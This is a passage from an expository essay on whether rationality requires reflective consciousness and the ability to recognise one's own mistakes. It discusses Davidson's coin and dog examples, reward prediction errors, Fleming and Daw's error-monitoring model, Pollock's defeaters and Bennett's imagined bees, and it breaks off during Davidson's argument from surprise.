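# Reflective consciousness, higher-order thought and recognising one's own mistakes

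## The question and the argument behind it

Reflective consciousness is the conscious awareness of one's own mental states as one's own. A person who has it is aware of the street in front of her, and also aware that she is seeing it, remembering it or having doubts about it. Some philosophers think that no creature can be rational without this awareness, and their argument concerns a creature's ability to recognise its own mistakes.

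In an example from the American philosopher Donald Davidson's *Rational Animals* (1982), a woman believes that there is a coin in her pocket, empties the pocket, finds no coin and thinks, "I was wrong." Her earlier belief that the pocket held a coin and her new belief that it is empty are both about the pocket, whereas the thought "I was wrong" is about the earlier belief. To have that thought, she must single out the earlier belief, take it to be hers and judge it false. A creature might conceivably replace the first belief with the second without ever having this further thought. The dispute is over whether a rational creature must be able to have it, and whether having it requires reflective consciousness.

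### Beliefs about coins and beliefs about beliefs

A first-order state is a mental state about the world, such as the belief that there is a coin in one's pocket. A higher-order state is a mental state about a mental state, such as the belief that one believes there is a coin in one's pocket. The second mental state can be someone else's, so a friend who thinks "she believes she has a coin" is also in a higher-order state.

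Metarepresentation means representing a representation as a representation, that is, as something that can be true or false. Representations can be mental, like thoughts, or public, like utterances and maps. In his *Introduction* to a collection on the subject, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2000) counts the thought "John believes that it will rain" as a mental representation of a mental one, and the thought "John said that it will rain" as a mental representation of a public one. Saying the first sentence aloud gives a public representation of a mental one, and saying the second gives a public representation of a public one. A traveller who decides that her map is out of date is therefore metarepresenting, although she is not thinking about anybody's mind.

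The concept of belief is the ability to think of someone as taking something to be true when it may be false. Suppose the friend saw the coin drop through a hole in the lining and now watches the woman pat her pocket at the ticket machine. If the friend understands that the woman falsely believes the coin is still there, the friend has the concept. Noticing what people believe and understanding that beliefs can be false may be separate abilities. *Awareness of belief* gives the example of Tom, who thinks that it isn't raining and is aware both of this belief and of Molly's belief that it is. One of the two beliefs must be false, but philosophers disagree about whether Tom must be able to understand that. The definition above includes this understanding because without it nobody could think "I was wrong".

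Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. For example, someone who cannot recall a name may feel that it is on the tip of her tongue and keep trying. It is harder to say whether she is also thinking about her own memory, and the term's history does not settle the question. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist John Flavell, who coined the term in the 1970s, used it to mean knowledge about cognition, and he classed it with the understanding of other people. Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens later described it as a feedback loop in which one level of processing carries out remembering or reasoning while another monitors and directs it. The encyclopedia divides current views into monist and dualist. Monists hold that uncertainty is metacognitive only if the creature judges that it is uncertain, which is a metarepresentation.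 Dualists hold that a feeling of uncertainty can guide a creature without any such judgement. If the dualists are right, a creature might detect some of its errors through such feelings, without thinking about any belief.

### Three things called "reflective"

The word "reflective" causes the most trouble of these terms, because writers use it for at least three things. The first is simply being conscious of being in a state. When the woman pats her pocket, she is aware that she takes the coin to be there, though she gives the belief no special attention. The second is deliberate introspection, in which she turns her attention inward and asks herself whether she really believes the coin is there or only hopes so. The third is reflecting on reasons, which means identifying something as evidence and judging how well it supports a belief. For example, she may consider that she put the coin there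 this morning but has bought a newspaper since.

In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó (2023) illustrate reflection on reasons with a man called Bill, who believes that the next railway strike will be called off. Asked why, Bill says he heard on the radio that the employers had accepted the workers' demands. He recognises that this news is relevant, as a weather forecast would not be, and that it makes a strike much less likely. To answer, Bill relies on a thought of the form "I believe this because of that", which is a thought about a thought. Melis and Monsó suspect that weighing evidence does not always require a thought of that form.

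Psychologists use "reflection" in yet another sense. They often measure it with small puzzles, such as what position a runner holds after overtaking whoever was in second place. Most people feel a pull towards "first" and have to slow down to reach the right answer, which is second. Melis and Kirsten Blakey (2025) point out in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* that someone can reason carefully to this answer without reflecting on reasons, because they can think only about runners and never ask what the evidence is or whether it supports the conclusion.

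Reflective consciousness is a matter of being conscious of one's own mental states. It does not require a habit of introspection, and it does not by itself involve weighing evidence. This is easy to overlook. A philosopher may show that rational belief requires reflection on reasons and then conclude that it requires reflective consciousness, when the only support for that conclusion is the similarity between the words "reflection" and "reflective".

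### Which sense of "rational"

Roughly speaking, starlings walk to food that is very close and fly to food that is farther away, which gives them the largest net gain of energy. This makes them rational in a sense that economists would recognise, the efficient pursuit of a goal. Experimenters have also described chimpanzees as rational, based on an "ultimatum game" in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other can accept the division or leave both with nothing. The chimpanzees accepted any share above zero. Humans, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) notes, typically prefer nothing to an unfair share, so by this standard the chimpanzees were more rational. Much writing on artificial intelligence likewise calls an agent rational if it chooses the actions that maximise its utility, a usage that *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025)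 traces to economics and game theory.

The starlings are also rational in a biological sense, because their foraging helps them to survive.

Neither sense of rationality is in dispute because, as Melis and Monsó explain, both apply very widely. A digestive system can be assessed for efficiency, and so can an addict who obtains as much of the drug as possible. Behaviour that serves survival is more common still, occurring even in plants. Anyone who claims that rationality is special to humans, or that it requires thoughts about one's own mistakes, must have a narrower sense in mind. Definitions based on logic are also broad. In *Rationality*, the psychologist Aaron Blaisdell (2018) defines being rational as reasoning based on logic and leaves the physical mechanism open, so a computing machine qualifies if logic governs its behaviour.

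The rationality that philosophers dispute is a creature's own responsiveness to reasons, which means forming and revising beliefs as the evidence warrants. When a person catches a ball, her belief about where the ball is and her desire to catch it explain why she reached out. Explaining each muscle twitch requires physiology, and natural selection explains only how humans came to be able to catch things at all. Melis and Monsó place the disputed kind of rationality at the level of the person's own beliefs and desires. A mechanism or a history of selection can explain the starlings' good choices without reference to anything the bird believes. Starlings may still have reasons of their own, but efficient foraging cannot settle whether they do.

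Philosophers disagree even about what this sense covers. Melis and Monsó imagine a thirsty gazelle that scans a waterhole, detects no predator and believes it is safe to drink. Then it hears a rustle in the bushes, changes its mind and runs. They say the gazelle has followed the evidence without thinking of it as evidence. Reflectivists, who hold that a belief is rational only if the believer can reflect on the reasons for it, would say that the gazelle reacts to its surroundings, perhaps cleverly, but doesn't respond to reasons. To avoid deciding the case in advance, the definition of responsiveness to reasons has to cover revision with or without thoughts about the evidence.

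"Rational" here contrasts with "non-rational", which describes a stone, rather than with "irrational". Davidson counts a creature as rational if it has any propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so, however confused or absurd they may be. A person with foolish beliefs is therefore rational in this sense, while a snail is not, and only a creature that has reason can be irrational. Some other definitions build consciousness into rationality. Savanah (2015), asking whether rats can reason, takes rationality to be a process of conscious, inferential reasoning. That usage is legitimate, but it makes the link between rationality and some form of consciousness true by definition. The claim that the two are linked is interesting only if one can first say what responding to reasons is and then show that consciousness must come with it.

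### The argument

The reasoning that starts from the empty pocket has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A rational creature must be able to recognise its own mistakes.
2. Recognising a mistake requires a higher-order state about one's own belief.
3. Such a state is, or requires, reflective consciousness.
4. So rationality requires reflective consciousness.

The argument is valid, at least when its conclusion is stated carefully. Because premise 1 concerns an ability, the three premises together imply that a rational creature must be capable of reflective consciousness, not that it is reflectively conscious whenever it believes something. A believer who spends most of the day without thinking about her own mind is therefore no counterexample.

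Premise 1 fits the reflectivism of Christine Korsgaard, for whom rational creatures are those that can assess their own grounds for belief and action. Davidson defends premise 2 with an account of surprise. Premise 3 looks most natural to someone who accepts the higher-order thought theory of consciousness, on which a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought that he or she is in it. Someone can hold one of these views and reject the others, so a good case for one premise does little to support the others.

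The argument appeals most to philosophers who believe that rationality separates humans from other animals, such as Davidson, Korsgaard and John McDowell, though on this subject they write more about language and reflection on reasons than about consciousness. Its opponents include Susan Hurley, Fred Dretske and Hilary Kornblith, who in different ways allow for responses to reasons without reflection. Their view fits the practice of comparative psychologists, who mostly assume that animals form beliefs from what they perceive.

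Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, accepts that a creature must be able to get things wrong for the reasons for its actions to be its own. But she thinks animals can meet this condition without full conceptual abilities, and that they can have reasons tied to a particular context, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". If being able to make mistakes is enough for having reasons, even without being able to recognise them, premise 1 is false.

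If the argument is sound, an animal that never has thoughts about its own beliefs is not rational, however well it copes, and people who describe it as weighing the evidence are speaking loosely. The same goes for infants. Davidson holds that a week-old baby is no more rational than a snail, though the baby will probably become rational and the snail will not. Older children are harder to classify. Melis and Blakey report that children have trouble explaining why they believe things until they are about five or six, yet well before that age a child who finds the red box empty stops believing that the toy is in it. A defender of the argument has to say either that the younger child already has the necessary higher-order thoughts but can't yet put them into words, or that she is not yet rational. In the second case, the defender also has to explain how a rational mind develops out of one that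 isn't.

Neither efficiency nor ordinary beliefs would be enough for a machine to recognise a mistake in the sense of premise 2. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and on that basis finds good reason to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. But a system could have many such beliefs, all of them first-order, and still be unable to recognise a mistake. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further. It describes responsiveness to reasons as a capacity to think and plan explicitly in terms of reasons, and suggests that current language models arguably have some of it. Anyone who accepts both that claim and the argument must conclude that those models are capable of reflective consciousness. Many people will find this hard to believe, and will therefore doubt one of the premises or doubt that the models respond to reasons.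 People can also argue in either direction about apes, inferring that they lack reason because they lack reflective consciousness, or that they have a richer inner life than most philosophers have allowed because they evidently have good sense.

This argument does not justify treating any of these creatures badly. Davidson believed that only humans have language, and therefore that only humans think. But he wrote in a footnote that he saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts or language than to those with them, and added "on the contrary".

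## From correcting an error to judging oneself wrong

Whether a rational creature must be able to recognise its own mistakes depends on what counts as recognising one. A thermostat responds when a room is colder than its setting. A historian who stands by every sentence of her book may still write in the preface that some of them are probably wrong. Both respond to error in some sense, but only the historian is thinking about her own beliefs. If a response like the thermostat's is enough, rational creatures obviously recognise their mistakes, but they can do so without thinking about their own beliefs. If recognition has to be like the historian's, it clearly requires such thought, but it is less obvious that every rational creature must be capable of it. The argument works only if both premises are true of the same kind of recognition.

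| Response to error | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a deviation | A thermostat turns on the heating | A response to the gap between an actual value and a target |
| Learning from a prediction error | A monkey that gets less juice than it expected expects less next time | A change in the system's own expectation |
| Acting on low confidence | A driver who is unsure of a road sign slows down to look again | A response before anything has gone wrong |
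| Dropping a belief on overriding evidence | A cook finds no tomatoes in the pantry and stops believing there are any | The replacement of a belief by its negation |
| Distrusting the grounds of a belief on undermining evidence | A visitor learns that the man who gave her directions is a liar | An assessment of the evidence, which leaves open whether the belief is true |
| Judging "my belief was false" | The woman with the empty pocket thinks "I was wrong" | A thought about a belief, as one's own and as false |
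| Judging "some of my present beliefs are probably false" | The historian writes her preface | Doubt about beliefs that one still holds and cannot pick out |

These abilities do not always build on one another. For example, a chess program can rate its confidence in a move without learning from a game.

### Correcting a room and correcting an expectation

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. Engineers call the three-degree difference an error, but the thermostat has not made a mistake, because its sensor correctly reads 17. It corrects the error by heating the room to match the setting. If the sensor sticks at 17 while the room climbs to 30, the heating stays on, because the thermostat has no other reading to compare with the faulty one.

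The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can assess behaviour as rational whenever describing it in terms of beliefs and desires is useful. Melis and Monsó note that, on this view, even a thermostat may be a rational agent, with a belief about the temperature and a desire to keep it within limits. They object that we can explain the thermostat's behaviour, like that of the foraging starlings, without mentioning beliefs.

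A system that learns from a prediction error changes itself. It compares the reward it expected with the reward it received and, under a simple learning rule, adds a fixed fraction of the difference to its old expectation. If the fraction is one tenth, an animal that expects 4 drops of juice and gets 10 will expect 4.6 drops next time. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, researchers generally agree that such differences drive learning but disagree about how the brain computes them.

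In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that the brain's signals of reward prediction errors are already representations of representations. He builds on work by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, who recorded from dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. The monkeys had learned to expect a squirt of juice about a second after a cue such as a light or a sound. When juice arrived without the cue, the neurons fired in a burst. When the cue came first, they fired at the cue and did not respond to the juice. When the cue came and the juice did not, their firing dropped below its usual level at the moment the juice was due. The neurons were therefore registering the difference between the reward the monkey expected and the reward it got.

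Shea then counts a state as a metarepresentation if the conditions for its being correct concern the content of another representation. Remarking that a price is lower than last week passes this test because the remark concerns what the price tag represents, whereas remarking that the tag came out of a dot-matrix printer concerns only its ink. The error signal also passes. In the juice example, a signal of "six more" is correct only if the stored expectation was 4 drops. Had the expectation been 7, the same signal would have been incorrect, although the monkey got the same amount of juice. Shea holds that the signal also works as an instruction to raise or lower the expectation in proportion to the error.

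The expected amount of juice can differ from the usual amount, especially early in learning, and the size of the signal then depends on the expectation. This favours Shea's reading over a sceptical one, on which the signal is only about juice and means that there was more of it than usual.

A more serious objection is that the signal involves no concept of belief. Proust (2019) writes that to reflect on one's mental processes, one needs concepts of mental states and of knowledge, and must assess whether one's beliefs are justified and true. Someone with the concept of belief can apply it to beliefs about coins, trains or other people, and can consider whether a belief is false before deciding what to do about it. But the error signal applies to only one kind of quantity, which it adjusts automatically. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* points out that the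 systems in Shea's account contain no model of what causes what. They hold a single estimate of the expected reward for each behaviour, and the signal indicates how inaccurate that estimate is.

Shea can accept all this, because he claims only that the signals have non-conceptual content, which an animal can have without possessing the relevant concepts. He and his critics largely agree about what the signals do. They disagree about whether a metarepresentation must represent another state *as* something true or false, or whether its correctness need only depend on the other state's content. This matters to the argument about rationality because, as Shea notes, scientists have found reward prediction errors in rodents and perhaps in insects. If such signals are higher-order states, higher-order states are so common that it is hard to believe they all bring reflective consciousness. Anyone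 who wants to keep the link between the two should therefore hold that higher-order states require the concept of belief.

### Rating a choice after making it

A driver who slows down to reread a sign is using her uncertainty to avoid a mistake, and laboratory animals that decline difficult tests may be doing the same. She may be responding only to the blurred sign, without thinking about her own mind. She also has not recognised an error. If she is unsure whether the limit is 30 or 50, she considers both reasonably likely, whereas someone who realises that she has misread the sign thinks her answer was probably wrong.

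Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, give a mathematical account of this difference. Their example is a person who judges whether something is moving left or right and then rates how likely she is to be correct. In the simplest model, a single noisy sample of the evidence determines both the choice and the rating. The rating can then never fall below 50%, because she chooses left only if the sample favours left or is neutral, and likewise for right. Yet people quickly notice many of their errors in simple laboratory tasks and sometimes change their answer. When they notice an error, they must think their first answer is less likely to be correct than the alternative.

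Fleming and Daw add a monitor that has its own sample of the evidence but no access to the sample behind the choice. The monitor receives the action, along with information about how noisy the two samples are and how closely they are related. It uses these and its own sample to infer the decider's probable state, and so how likely the action is to have been correct. They call this a second-order computation.

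The calculation is easy to follow with only two possible samples. Assume that left and right are equally likely beforehand and that the two samples err independently. The decider's sample is 70% reliable and indicates left, so the system chooses left. Judged by that sample alone, the choice has a 70% chance of being correct. The monitor's sample is 90% reliable and indicates right. If the movement was really to the left, the chance of getting this combination was 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, because the decider's sample was right and the monitor's was wrong. If the movement was to the right, the chance was 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability that left was correct is therefore

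0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) ≈ 0.21,

or about 21%. If the monitor's sample had also indicated left, the answer would have been about 95%.

A monitor can detect the decider's errors only if its information can differ from the decider's. When the two samples are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the model reduces to the simple one, which cannot detect errors. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, the monitor became worse at telling right choices from wrong ones when its sample was more correlated with the decider's, even though the sample was just as precise.

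The model also predicts that people will judge their accuracy better after acting than before, because an action carries information about the state that produced it. Fleming and Daw found support for this in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Those who decided before rating their confidence were better at telling their correct answers from their errors than those who rated first. Their confidence was also lower overall, as the model predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which people's ratings became more efficient when information about their own action was available. Their confidence also fell in one of the two. In the anagram experiment, people who rated later may also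 have had longer to process the evidence, which could account for part of the gain.

The monitor may represent only the direction of movement, and not a decision. Fleming and Daw describe its task as equivalent to inferring another person's performance, and their equations are the same whether the decider and the monitor are two people or parts of one. This suggests that the monitor represents a decider who can be right or wrong. But 21% is also the probability that the movement was to the left, given a clue for left that is 70% reliable and a clue for right that is 90% reliable. The monitor could treat the key press as a clue about the movement, as a sailor treats a weathervane as a clue about the wind.

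Two further points favour the second reading. Fleming and Daw discuss an intermediate model in which more evidence about the movement arrives after the choice. This system can also rate its choice below 50% without inferring anything about the decider. In the example with two samples, a monitor could store two numbers, 95% for when its sample agrees with the action and 21% for when it does not, and would not need to infer anything from moment to moment. The model allows this because it specifies what a system computes but leaves open how the brain does it.

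A change in the decider's reliability could help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the person is tired, and the decider's sample becomes only 55% reliable. The chance that left was correct falls from 21% to about 12%. A monitor that represents the decider's reliability separately could make this adjustment as soon as it had evidence of the tiredness, while a monitor with two stored numbers would have to learn new ones from experience. Adjusting without this relearning would show that the system keeps track of how good its decisions are. That is closer to "I was wrong" than a dopamine signal is, but a system can keep track of a decider's reliability without thinking that the decider believes anything, just as it could for a weathervane.

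### Evidence against a belief and evidence against its grounds

The American philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can take away a person's justification for a belief. McGrath (2021) sets out Pollock's definitions in *Undercutting Defeat*. A reason is a mental state, such as another belief or a visual experience, on which someone can base a justified belief. A defeater is a further mental state such that the reason and the defeater together no longer justify the belief.

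Overriding evidence, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater, is a reason to think that a belief is false. Undermining evidence, which he called an undercutting defeater, is a reason to doubt that the grounds for a belief indicate that it is true. McGrath imagines someone reading on the news site Buzzfeed that an official persuaded a person to commit perjury. If two major newspapers then independently report that the official did not do this, their reports are overriding evidence. The reader should stop believing the story, and might come to believe that the official is innocent. If she instead learns that Buzzfeed relied on one anonymous source with a personal interest in the matter, that is undermining evidence. The official may still be guilty, but the article is no longer a good reason to think so, and the reader should suspend judgement or at least become less confident.

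The gazelle that heard a rustle at the waterhole responded to overriding evidence, apparently without thinking about its beliefs. McGrath argues that evidence for and against a belief can have its proper weight even if the believer has no view about that weight. Otherwise, young children and higher animals might have no overriding evidence.

Responding to undermining evidence seems to demand more. Melis and Blakey describe a visitor who asks a stranger the way to the post office and then hears from a traffic warden that the stranger is a pathological liar. To respond properly, she must identify what the stranger told her as her evidence and judge it likely to mislead. They think people can reach such a judgement by simple steps. For example, a new colleague called Sam promises to come to a meeting, join the others for lunch and send a document, but does none of these. Each time, his absence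 or silence overrides a belief about what he would do. Someone who generalises from these occasions comes to think that Sam is unreliable, which undermines his next promise.

Melis and Blakey hold that a child can group Sam's statements together and distrust them before she can have thoughts about thoughts. One might object that evidence is always evidence *for believing* something, so nobody can think of Sam's word as bad evidence without thinking about beliefs. Melis and Blakey concede this for someone who fully grasps what evidence is, but they hold that a child can begin with a partial grasp, which is enough for her to distrust Sam's statements as a group.

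Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, ties undermining evidence more closely to higher-order thought. He imagines a woman who tastes milk and concludes that it is fresh. Her verdict depends largely on smell, but she believes that smell plays no part in it. Someone she trusts then tells her that she is subject to random hallucinations of smell. According to Sturgeon, she may reasonably go on believing that the milk is fresh, although her actual grounds are now suspect. The news would undermine her belief only if she also thought that it rested on smell. He concludes that undermining evidence always works together with a belief about what one's belief is based on, while overriding evidence works alone.

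Casullo rejects that contrast in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018). McGrath accepts part of it. He argues that Sturgeon has found a further kind of defeat, which depends on what people *think* their beliefs rest on, even when they are mistaken about this. Where one belief rests on another, McGrath sees no need for higher-order beliefs. In Sturgeon's own example, a pollster finds that 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen Texans say they will vote Republican, infers that roughly 87% of all Texans will, and then learns that the respondents chose their answers by tossing a coin. She can see that the poll is worthless by thinking about respondents and coins, without thinking about her own beliefs.

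McGrath agrees with Sturgeon that Pollock's account has a problem when the grounds for a belief are an experience. Suppose an object looks red, and the viewer learns that the lighting makes other colours look red. On Pollock's definition, this undermines her belief that the object is red because it gives her reason to doubt that she would be having this experience unless the object were red, and that doubt is about her own mind. A response to undermining evidence is therefore stronger evidence of higher-order thought in some cases than in others. Researchers who use such evidence in experiments with children and animals need to establish which kind of case they have set up.

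### Bees that contradict one another

In his book *Rationality* (1964), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined honey bees, whose dances direct other bees to food, acquiring new abilities one at a time until they could rightly be called rational. By "rationality" he meant whatever sets human intellect apart from that of other animals. In *Preface of second edition of Rationality*, Bennett (1986) recalls that he began with a puzzle about an amoeba that oozes away from a drop of acid. He could not explain why this did not show that the amoeba thought there was acid behind it.

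Dennett, in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, retraces Bennett's argument about bees. Real bees dance in a regular way, but in Bennett's view they do not have rules for dancing, because to have a rule a creature must be able to break it. He therefore imagines bees that sometimes break the rules, and others that respond with a special performance, which he calls a denial, when and only when they know that a dance has broken them. He then adds dances about the past and the future, dances about danger as well as food, and dances made of parts that the bees can recombine. Denials must also be open to challenge, or a single irresponsible bee could quickly destroy the whole community's reasons. The bees therefore need another kind of denial, for when a bee has given a bad reason for a claim. Such a denial requires some appreciation that a good form of reasoning is good on every occasion.

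These modifications separate abilities that usually occur together in people. An unmodified bee that flies to a patch, finds no flowers and searches elsewhere may have responded to overriding evidence. A bee that denies the dance also treats it as something that can be wrong. This is metarepresentation of a public representation, like the traveller's judgement about her map. Denying that another bee has given a good reason resembles a response to undermining evidence. But none of these bees has judged one of its own beliefs to be false.

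A bee could deny its own earlier dance, and that would look very much like "I was wrong". It is less clear whether the bee would be thinking about a *belief*. Bennett suggests that whether behaviour without language justifies crediting an animal with a thought involving some concept depends partly on whether an observer needs that concept to describe the pattern of behaviour. An observer can describe the denials by mentioning dances, rules and food. But suppose the bees had one performance for honest mistakes and another for lies. The two false dances might be identical, with no flowers in either case, so the observer would have to mention what the dancer believed. If bees could draw this distinction about themselves as well as others, there would be good reason to credit them with the concept of belief.

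Bennett himself put the boundary at beliefs about the past and general beliefs. He concluded that creatures without language can have neither, and that each kind requires the other. He retracted his arguments in 1976, but by 1986 he thought he had been too hasty and that they were still worth considering. If he was right, no animal without language can think "I was wrong", because that thought is about the past. His conclusion would not extend to every thought about one's own mind. He had once argued that even the thought "I think ..." requires a capacity for judgements about the past, but he later came to regard that argument as a mistake.

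Dennett criticises Bennett for leaving no room between creatures that have reasons and creatures that do not. Gazelles leap high in front of a pursuing lion, which advertises how hard they would be to catch. Natural selection has favoured the leaping for this reason, although the gazelle may not know the reason. Dennett adds that, by Bennett's standard, young children would not count as communicating until they showed clear evidence of having reasons for what they say, and by then they have already performed thousands of speech acts.

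Real bees are also more discriminating than Bennett's starting point suggests. BFHU's *Honeybees Adjust Their Dances Based on Information Reliability* describes work by Oxman, Feinerman and Shafir, who found that bees put more effort into recruiting others when the information in their dance is honest. Sharoni Shafir says the system promotes honest dancers and quietens signals when information is ambiguous. This resembles acting on low confidence, which a bee could do without denying a dance.

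### "It may not rain" and "my belief may be false"

A farmer who is 80% confident that it will rain has what philosophers call a credence of 0.8, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Her credence that it will stay dry is 0.2, and both credences are about the weather. She can express her doubt by saying "It may not rain", which could be true even if nobody had any beliefs. To conclude "My belief that it will rain may be false", which can be true only if she has that belief, she needs the extra premise "I believe that it will rain", which is a thought about her own mind.

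A credence below 1 in rain expresses doubt only about the weather. A creature could have precise credences about everything it encountered, and revise them perfectly as evidence came in, without any idea that it had beliefs. It might not even have anything to call a mistake. If the day stays dry, a credence of 0.8 in rain was less accurate than a credence of 0.3, but it was not false, as the flat belief "it will rain" would have been.

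Even a person who has the concept of belief cannot sensibly think "I believe that it will rain, and it won't", though she can think "I believed that it would rain, and I was wrong". As soon as she judges a belief false, she no longer holds it. So when she judges a particular belief of hers false, it is normally one she has given up. She can find fault with her current beliefs only in general terms, as the historian does in her preface.

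The historian's thought is reasonable even if she is nearly certain of every sentence. Suppose her book makes 100 independent claims and she is 99% confident of each. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one is false. A creature without the concept of belief might in principle reach the same figure by listing the 100 claims and calculating how likely they are to all be true. But the historian can think that some of her beliefs are false without listing them or having any of them in mind, and she can apply the thought to everything she learned from a teacher who has since turned out to be careless. The thought also gives her a reason to let a colleague check the sentences she feels most certain of.

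## Davidson's argument that every believer needs the concept of belief

In *Rational Animals*, a 1981 lecture reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) argues that a creature must have the concept of belief to have any beliefs at all. No creature, on this view, could have beliefs about weather, food or danger, like the farmer's "It may not rain", but none about belief. Davidson counts every believer as rational. If he is right, a rational creature must be able to recognise its own mistakes, and it does so by having beliefs about its beliefs.

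Davidson had defended the same view in *Thought and talk* (1975), in a passage so short that Fellows quotes all of it in *Animal Belief*. Davidson wrote that nobody can have a belief "unless he understands the possibility of being mistaken", and that this requires grasping the contrast between true and false belief. Many readers were not persuaded, so he tried a different approach in *Rational Animals*. He was modest about the result, putting the word "argument" in quotation marks and later writing that his considerations were not a proof and depended partly on "what I think we know about creatures like us".

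### The dog at the wrong tree

Davidson begins with a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. People watching from a window would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost surely be right.

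Davidson treats semantic opacity as a mark of belief. Belief reports are semantically opaque because replacing one description of a thing with another description of the same thing can turn a true report into a false one. For example, suppose an oak is the oldest tree nearby, but a neighbour wrongly thinks the maple is older. He may believe that a cat is in the oak and deny that it is in the oldest tree. Now suppose a dog chasing the cat seems to believe that it is in the oak. Does the dog also believe that the cat is in the oldest tree? If the cat escaped up the same oak during an earlier chase, does the dog believe that it has returned to its previous refuge? Such questions have answers when they are about a person, but Davidson finds it hard to make sense of them when they are about the dog.

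One could avoid choosing a description of the tree by saying only that the dog thinks, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it. Davidson replies that the dog must still have some way of picking the tree out. If it thinks of the oak as a tree, it needs general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. The dog need not hold any particular one of these beliefs, but if it holds none of them, nothing makes its belief a belief about a tree. In Davidson's view, every belief depends in this way on a network of others, most of which must be true.

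Fellows discusses George Graham's reply that a dog can believe a cat has run up a tree while knowing nothing about soil or leaves, because the dog has its own stock of concepts. Graham added that a musicologist and a layman can both believe that Horowitz was a better classical pianist than Rubinstein, although the musicologist knows far more about music. Fellows answers that the two people can share this belief only because they share many other beliefs. This is a good reason to doubt that the dog shares the neighbour's belief about the oak, but a weaker reason to deny that the dog has any belief, since the dog may think of the oak simply as a tall thing that cats climb.

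Observers would still need some discipline in deciding what the dog believes. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought such discipline was impossible, and that people who credit animals with beliefs are imagining themselves in the animal's place and speaking for it. Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, disagrees, and his discussion of an experiment with cockerels suggests what the discipline would involve. Peter Marler and his colleagues found that a cockerel that sees an apparent predator is most likely to give an alarm call when a hen is in the next cage. It is less likely to call beside another cockerel, and almost never does beside an empty cage. This did not satisfy Bennett, because the bird could see into the next cage and might have been reacting automatically to two sights at once. He wanted to know whether experience could change what the cockerel treated as evidence that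 a hen was there.

The same test would work for Malcolm's dog. Suppose scent, rustling leaves or the sight of a tail can each lead it to the right tree, and that after failing to find the cat at the oak several times, it stops relying on the direction the cat was running. It would then be natural to say that the dog has a belief about where the cat is, because the clues have nothing else in common. This would narrow the choice between "oak", "tree" and "tall thing" as the best way to express the belief, but would not settle it.

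Davidson concedes that the arguments from semantic opacity and the network of beliefs do not prove his case, and suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, which defends the view that animals can have simple thoughts, reaches a similar verdict. It finds these preliminary arguments more instructive than the claim that belief requires the concept of belief.

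Davidson thinks beliefs come only in large sets, so he expects a sharp difference between creatures with beliefs and creatures without them. He calls the distinction "dramatic", although he allows for borderline cases. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026) argues instead that a vast number of species probably have beliefs and that the boundary is fuzzy. Its reason is that belief is a natural kind, roughly a category that exists in nature whether or not anyone has defined it precisely.

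### The heat-seeking missile

Davidson admits that crediting dogs and frogs with beliefs and desires helps us explain and predict what they do, much as it does with people, and that nobody has a practical alternative. He responds with the example of someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles, watches one follow an aeroplane, and supposes that it wants to destroy the plane and believes that it can do so by moving as it does. Having no better explanation, this observer may be justified, but he is wrong. Davidson knows better because he knows that the desire and the beliefs belonged to the people who designed and built the missile.

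Animals, unlike missiles, have no designers, so the missile example cannot show that a dog's apparent beliefs really belong to somebody else. It shows only that a description can be useful for prediction and still be false. Davidson himself says that many animals behave in far more varied and humanlike ways than missiles do, and that there is often no better explanation of their behaviour than one that attributes beliefs to them. To show that the dog has no beliefs, he has to name something that belief requires and that a dog's behaviour cannot supply.

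### Startled or surprised

Malcolm thought that a dog could believe the cat was in the oak but could not have *the thought* that the cat was there, because the dog would have to be aware of its own awareness, which would require language. Donald Weiss objected that a creature without language could show this higher kind of thinking too. He imagined Arthur, a superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone while people observe him through one-way mirrors.

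Arthur has learned that metal softens in a fire. One day he heats a shiny new metal, hammers it and finds it as hard as before. He tries again more slowly, with the same result. He paces about restlessly, then sits staring ahead for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he leaps up, piles a lot of wood on the fire, heats the metal again and hammers it out. Weiss took this behaviour as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs.

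Davidson complains that Weiss's choice of words takes for granted what the story should establish. But he agrees that it matters whether Arthur is surprised, because if he is, he has both beliefs and reflective thoughts. Davidson explains why with the example of the coin. A loud bang can startle a person who had no opinion about whether there would be one. Someone who empties her pocket and is *surprised* to find no coin must have believed that there was one. She must also notice that what she believed differs from what she believes now, and so come to think that her earlier belief was false. His reasoning runs as follows:

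1. To have any belief, a creature must have a large stock of beliefs.
2. A creature with such a stock must be capable of surprise about some things.
3. Surprise, unlike being startled, requires awareness of a contrast between what one believed and what one now believes.
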